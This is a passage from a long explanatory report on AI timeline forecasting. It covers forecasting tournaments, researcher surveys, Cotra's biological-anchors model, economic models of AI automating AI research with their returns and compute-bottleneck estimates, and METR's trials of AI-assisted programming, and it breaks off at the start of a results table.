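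Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution some forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software had no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Nobody recorded what AI researchers expected, though Steinhardt suspects that most would have done worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any AI.

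Some forecasters corrected the error within a year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) grades them. The MATH record had risen to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again much too low.

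### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. Hadshar describes its design in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other possible catastrophes. Over four months they made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

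One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely the participants had thought this and three other results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
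|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The evidence of bias is much weaker than this, because better language models raised all four scores together.

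The participants underestimated progress in software, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They made the usual error of being too optimistic about large physical projects. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

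On the 38 questions the institute could grade, individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and they often did worse.

None of the AI systems that reached gold at the 2025 olympiad solved the sixth and hardest problem, but several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026 (Cotra, *Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Forecasts about research mathematics may have been too slow as well. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference by the end of the year. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples. She thought AI had beaten her prediction in spirit, though several people told her that it could not yet explain such results well enough to write the paper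 alone.

The tournament's longer forecasts are still open. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", which has to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The experts did better on the four AI results, but that may not make their date more reliable. Over all 38 graded questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no connection between a participant's accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

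### What AI researchers expected, from 2016 to 2026

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences four times. Each time she asked when machines would be able to do every task, and every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. The dates at which the combined forecast reaches 50% come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and, for the latest survey, from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026):

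| Survey | Every task | Wait | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 18 years in about two and a half years. An unbiased group should revise its dates later about as often as earlier, so a large shift in one direction suggests that the earlier respondents underestimated progress. It doesn't prove this, because the milestone has not arrived and the later respondents may be the ones who are wrong.

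For smaller tasks, however, Grace and colleagues found that the expected date moved later between the 2016 and 2023 surveys for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both. Researchers in 2016 may have been too optimistic about particular tasks but too pessimistic about all of them together, which fits the even balance of early and late dates in Asterisk's tally.

The wording of the questions matters as much as the year. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the others for the chance by certain years. On the task question, people who named a year expected a wait of 17 years, while the answers of people who gave chances implied a wait of 34. The gap between tasks and occupations is larger, at 56 years in the latest survey, and nobody has fully explained it. The occupation question came after questions about surgeons, truck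 drivers and other particular jobs, which may have reminded people of the difficulties. Since the wording stayed much the same from survey to survey, the shift towards earlier dates is more informative than any single date.

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. About 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and it thinks employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

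Newer surveys disagree widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. Both dates assume that the panel will reach this agreement before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it won't moves the experts' median to around 2057.

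In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers a looser question, about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said it already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. The median respondent expects it by about 2030, although 52% of the researchers also thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Part of the gap of two decades or more must come from the different definitions, because a researcher who thinks such AI already exists could hardly forecast its arrival for 2050.

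On a short-range question in the same survey, AI came close to the panel's forecast within weeks. The institute asked the experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left.

### How biological anchors arrived at 2050

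For several years the most influential timeline came from a report that Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how to build it, she estimated how much computation it would take to train and when that much would become affordable.

Her estimates of the requirement came from biology, hence the name "biological anchors". One anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Others assumed an artificial network that computes about as much per second as a human brain. The training such a network needs depends on how long it must work on a task before its performance can be judged, and Cotra considered times from seconds to years. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability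 distribution.

For the supply side she multiplied three quantities:

**effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms**

Spending on the largest training run was rising, and chips were getting cheaper. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same result with less computation, which has the same effect as more chips. If effective computation grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is:

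**years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the level Cotra was forecasting at around twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. He says she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that constant rate, a trillionfold increase would take 21.6 years, until about 2042. Cotra's median was later, around 2050, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.

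### Why Cotra moved to 2040

Two years later Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, mainly because she had changed the milestone. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought AI that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because it would soon develop AI that could do the rest. This is the feedback argument, and it also lowers the requirement, since one field should be easier to automate than all of them.

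A system that only had to do AI research might also not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that had added a lot of computation to her estimate. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Scores on benchmarks such as MATH had also risen faster than forecasters predicted.

Cotra acknowledged that she might be biased in either direction. A large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, which gave her a reason to move too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her timeline was too long and hardly any that it was too short.

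### The input that was wrong

Alexander thinks most of the model has held up. Larger training runs did produce more capable AI, and Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. He attributes the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated 200%, which means the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition. It found that between 2012 and 2019, researchers had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, by a factor of 44. The computation needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test but could not tune them to a transformative model that did not exist yet. The adjustment was sensible but went in the wrong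 direction. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without the adjustment, her estimate of the rate would have been far too low.

The same twelve orders of magnitude show how much this one input matters:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6× | 21.6 | About 2042 |
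| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| All of Epoch AI's figures | 10.7× | 11.7 | About 2032 |

John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into a more elaborate successor to Cotra's model, got 2030.

In the waiting-time formula, Cotra's mistake was in the pace of progress. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, effective computation grew about 1.85 times as fast as she assumed. AI's contribution to AI research explains little of the difference, because by Alexander's account it had barely begun to have an effect. A forecast can therefore be too slow even when AI isn't speeding up its own development, because people put more money and effort into the field or because the forecaster measured the old trend badly.

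When Alexander calls her conclusion twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what forecasters believe now. Transformative AI has not arrived, and nobody has tested her estimate of the remaining work. If transformative AI needs a thousand times more computation than her model implied, supplying it would take another three years at Epoch AI's growth rate, if that growth continues.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part, and a pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, noticed how much the model depended on such guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that she used single values for important inputs where she should have used ranges. This made the final distribution too narrow, and it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

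### Benchmarks and paid work

A sceptic can accept that all of these forecasts were too slow and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Benchmark questions have clear answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on similar questions. Most jobs are not like that, so forecasters may have underestimated AI's test results without underestimating its usefulness.

A survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI, offers one check. At the end of 2024 they forecast where AI would be a year later. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so one might have expected them to be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

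| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks and worst on revenue, the one measure in the table that depends on customers finding AI useful. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion. Even from the right starting point, the growth rates most forecasters had in mind would have given less than $20 billion. Revenue is only a rough measure of usefulness, since customers also pay to experiment.

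The Remote Labor Index more directly tests the sceptics' point that there is a gap between test results and paid work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. AI had reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad three months earlier, so the sceptics were right about the gap at that time.

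Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.2 running at high effort. AI performance on paid work had lagged behind performance on the tests, but much of that gap closed in those thirteen months.

At that score the best agent still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects, and freelance projects are tidier than most jobs because they have a written brief and a finished product. Cotra made predictions about tasks that involve more people. In January 2026 she thought there was an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake, and a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100. In August she was unsure about the party and judged the wedding very far off. By then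 AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, and she thought milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Many forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred, including some by the same people. Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey but underestimated revenue.

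AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve olympiad gold by 2025. The site's failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because five forecasts are a tiny sample and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones.

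Some failed predictions came true later than forecast. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did so in time, but it happened later. The report finds that its failed predictions were more often wrong about timing than about direction.

The too-fast forecasts on the ledger are mostly about jobs and come mostly from people who run AI companies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar division when he graded forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, AI experts were somewhat too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. He estimates that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as forecast.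 The robotaxi milestones that companies have reached also fall within that range. The Waterloo students were likewise too optimistic about their own work, while their observers were too pessimistic about it.

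## The feedback argument: a model of AI that speeds up AI research

AI contributed little to the rapid progress that made Cotra's 2020 forecast too slow. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, so a forecaster who extends the old trend may underestimate progress for a new reason. The size of that error depends on how strongly improvements in AI speed up further AI research.

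### From Good's remark to Davidson's models

In 1965, I. J. Good returned to his idea of machines that design better machines and wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this line in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and dispute "unquestionably". Each generation of machines may be better at research than the last, but further improvements may also be harder to find. Good's conclusion follows only if the first effect is stronger.

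In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation could make economic growth accelerate. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of AI progress that covered software, chip design and spending, in which AI gradually took over the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth asked whether progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, without more chips. This is the fastest version of the feedback loop, because a company can use better software almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

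### When each improvement brings the next one sooner

Eth and Davidson begin with an imaginary laboratory whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest improvements come first, so the next doubling takes more papers. The outcome depends on how many more:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
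|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples each time, progress slows down. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the later doublings together fit into eight months. If the model were literally true, the software would be infinitely good by the end of those eight months. That can't happen, so the acceleration has to stop, at the latest when the software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do.

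The general version uses an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in the whole economy. Let A be the level of software and R the research effort that goes into improving it:

**growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)**

Here c is a constant, and the exponent λ describes how much adding research effort speeds up progress at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

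As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

**growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ − β)**

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, the returns parameter r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, which gives these figures when λ is 1:

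| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.63 |

Over a year or two, whether r is above or below 1 matters less than discussions of the feedback argument often suggest when they treat r = 1 as the line between an explosion and little change. Suppose AI takes over the research and the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates, but the seventh doubling still takes half a month. A feedback loop that eventually dies out could therefore bring a milestone forward by years, provided that AI can do the research.

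### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all of AI research, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did it. They count how often the software doubled in efficiency, count how often the research effort doubled, and divide. Eth and Davidson collected the results of Epoch AI's analyses of five fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
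| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |

Ho and Whitfill (2025), two writers at Epoch AI, later added an estimate of r for language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

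As their title suggests, Ho and Whitfill do not trust these numbers much. They measured research effort by published papers, which leaves out unpublished work at companies and ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work on image recognition. They had only an average rate of improvement for the output, so they had to assume that software improved steadily. They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022, and their figures for it give an r of about 0.96, on the other side of the threshold. The estimates also share data and methods, so they are not independent evidence.

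Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, shows how much judgement it takes to turn such data into a forecast. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, which should be worth more than extra copies. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then reduce it to 3, because the computing power for experiments would no longer be growing. They reduce it again to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have the easy ideas that each larger generation of hardware makes possible. They also expect some of the best improvements to be used up by 2030, which lowers the estimate to 1.2. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. If any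 one of their adjustments is a sixth too generous, the median falls to 1.

Even an exact value of r would not determine how fast AI progress becomes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, work through the equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), they find that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way.

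However, a λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes the work go 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of one and a half.

### Experiments need chips

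So far the model has left out the computing power for experiments, in which researchers train models to test their ideas. A common way to combine it with labour is a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas. METR (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project assumes something similar for labour and compute. With illustrative exponents, it looks like this:

**pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45**

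Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling the labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

The results depend heavily on the exponents, which are uncertain. Davidson and Houlden give labour and compute an exponent of 0.5 each. Ho and Whitfill put labour's exponent at about a third, because AI companies spend roughly two thirds of their research money on compute, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its exponent.

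| Labour's exponent | Pace with twice the labour | Pace with ten times the labour | r needed for acceleration with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.46× | 3.5× | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 2 |
| 0.33 | 1.26× | 2.2× | 3 |

The last column follows from the earlier derivation. If the chips stay the same, better software increases only the labour, so its effect on research is weaker and r has to be higher to compensate. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their own estimates should be divided by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. At those values, the feedback loop dies out.

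Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller adjustment for the same problem, reducing r only from 4 to 3. They argue that the most informative experiments are about as large as the newest models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies could never run many more such experiments from one year to the next, yet software still improved quickly. The size of this adjustment accounts for most of the disagreement about r. If Davidson and Houlden had divided by three, as Ho and Whitfill do, their calculation would have ended near 0.5 instead of 1.2.

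Their forecast of fast progress depends less on r than on the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but under their formula software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because chips are limited and 30 researchers working in parallel achieve less than 30 times as much as one. After comparing this with other methods, they settle on a median estimate of eight times as fast. After that jump, their median values imply that each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates. Overall, they give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

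### Whether thought can replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas formula may overstate the feedback, because it implies that a company can always go faster by adding labour, however few chips it has. Writers at Epoch AI have argued that labour and experiments may be complements, like bakers and ovens, so that a company with plenty of one eventually gains nothing from adding more of it without more of the other. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could improve algorithms more than tenfold.

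Economists describe this with a more general formula, in which an extra parameter, ρ, measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0 it is the Cobb-Douglas formula. When ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling, even with unlimited labour. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows that a small change in ρ matters a lot. If labour and compute are equally important at the start, the ceiling is about 30 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and about six times at ρ = −0.4.

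Such a ceiling is measured relative to the calculation's starting point, which is a weakness. Imagine a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher. If ρ is −0.4 and the inputs have equal weight at that starting point, adding brilliant colleagues could never make the company more than about six times faster. Real AI companies work far more than six times as fast as one slow researcher would. So either the formula fails over such large changes or its weights have to change with the starting point. Either way, a ceiling calculated from today's companies is doubtful.

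Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied AI companies' spending to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can replace people with chips should have responded by buying far more chips per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have changed little. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the percentage increase in the ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If this figure is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, they consider a software explosion implausible.

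Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, 2.58 and −0.10. The first counts all the computing power used for research. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the newest models a company could run, and these became more expensive as the models grew. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu can't tell from the data which version is right. Lacking anything better, they also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that ratio changed much over the decade, they say, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

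The argument therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. As software improves, an experiment of a given size needs less computation, so a company with a fixed number of chips can run more of them. But if each experiment has to be as large as the newest model, the number of experiments stays the same, because better software also makes the newest model larger.

Eth and Davidson think researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more promising ideas, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. These are good reasons to expect AI labour to substitute for some computing power, but they don't show how much. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring this by randomly assigning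 researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, though only a rich company could afford that at the largest scale.

Training time is a separate limit, because a large run can take three months or more and researchers can't use the model until it finishes, however many of them there are. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, since a company could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, the company could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

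### Improvements that work only at scale

Every estimate of r above assumes that researchers produced the past improvements in software, but chips may account for some of them. Earlier work had found that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of that gain.

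Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced its components one by one with older versions, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding improvements from other published studies brought the total they could explain to less than a factor of 100 at that scale.

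Most of the missing gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Together with a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, this switch accounts for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for modern scales are extrapolations.

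If they are right, part of the apparent return to research came from buying more chips, and AI could achieve less with a fixed supply of chips than one would predict from the old data. Cunningham and colleagues accept that most past improvements favoured large scales, but suggest this was because companies expected to have more chips every year. Researchers therefore looked for methods that would suit larger models and had little reason to look for ones that would make the most of a fixed supply. In that case, nobody knows how many methods of the second kind remain to be found.

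### Weak links

AI might also do most of AI research but not all of it. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work instantly, while people have to do the last tenth at their usual speed. If they spend all their time on that tenth, research goes ten times faster, and further improvements to the AI don't speed it up any more. Economists call such a task a weak link because it limits the whole however good the rest becomes. Cunningham and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones for a version of this argument, in which extra computing power for AI researchers helps less and less if the number of people stays the same.

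In the same way, AI might improve only some of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute. If AI cuts the compute one of them needs to almost nothing, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model, where checking is expensive.

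The usual reply is that AI will take over more of the tasks that limit the pace. If people's share of the work falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the limit rises from ten times the old pace to twenty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better AI both does its existing tasks more efficiently and takes over some of the tasks that only people could do. The speedup then depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware together in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such limits, but they add that nobody has data on which tasks will be automated last or how much they will slow the rest.

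### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare today's AI with the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so they took r to be about 1. They estimated that 1% more efficient software adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must make research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% per point.

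Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff came to estimate that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if research sped up by the same factor, each point would add only about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, so the true figure is probably lower.

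They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but they also think that the gain per point is rising. An average over 16 points could hide a recent gain well above 9%. AI can also affect timelines before it passes the threshold, because the threshold assumes a fixed number of chips and people, and companies are still adding both. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That speedup is compatible with a feedback loop that would die out without more chips or people.

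### What feedback does to a date

Suppose six years of work remain before some milestone, measured at the historical pace, and AI progress now runs at 1.7 times that pace. If the pace stays there, the wait is 6 ÷ 1.7, or 3.5 years. If it starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, much more of the work gets done towards the end. Adding up the progress over time gives:

**waiting time = log₂(1 + 0.69 × remaining work ÷ starting pace)**

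For six years of work, that is 1.8 years. Now suppose the forecaster made the usual planner's mistake, and the milestone really requires twelve years of work:

| Pace of progress | Wait for 6 years of work | Wait for 12 years of work | Delay from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 6 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| Steady at 1.7 | 3.5 years | 7.1 years | 3.5 years |
| Starts at 1.7, grows 25% a year | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
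| Starts at 1.7, doubles yearly, stops at 3 | 2.2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| Starts at 1.7, doubles yearly | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 0.8 years |

If progress is steady, a forecaster who overlooks half of the work will predict a date three and a half years too early. If the pace doubles every year, the same mistake makes her date only about nine months too early, because the overlooked work comes at the end, when progress is fastest. A forecaster who is confident of rapid feedback can therefore accept all the evidence that projects such as dams, theses and robotaxis finish late, and still hardly change her date.

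This result comes entirely from the assumed growth. In both of the last two rows, the pace starts at 1.7 times the historical pace and doubles yearly at first, but if a shortage of experiments stops the rise at three times the historical pace, the mistake again shifts the forecast by two years. The yearly doubling is also an assumption, because with fixed chips the equation makes each doubling come sooner than the last if r is above 1, and makes the pace fall if r is below 1. The forecaster has to choose a growth rate, and she may be as optimistic about that as about the amount of work. If she says that twelve years of work will take 2.6 years, she is also predicting that AI will be improving at ten times its historical pace by the end of those 2.6 years.

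## How much AI speeds up research tasks: a randomised trial and OpenAI's records

The strength of the feedback depends partly on how much faster people do research with AI than without it. The most reliable way to measure this is to randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then time the work. METR has tried this twice with programmers. In early 2025, it found that AI slowed them down. It repeated the experiment later that year, but the results are hard to interpret because so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI.

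### METR's 2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, and the developer recorded how long the work took.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

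Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. With AI, the developers would think it took 80 minutes when it actually took 119. They believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers were using the AI of early 2025 on code they already knew well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released as the trial began, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. A year later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours.

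### Why the second trial failed

METR began again in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
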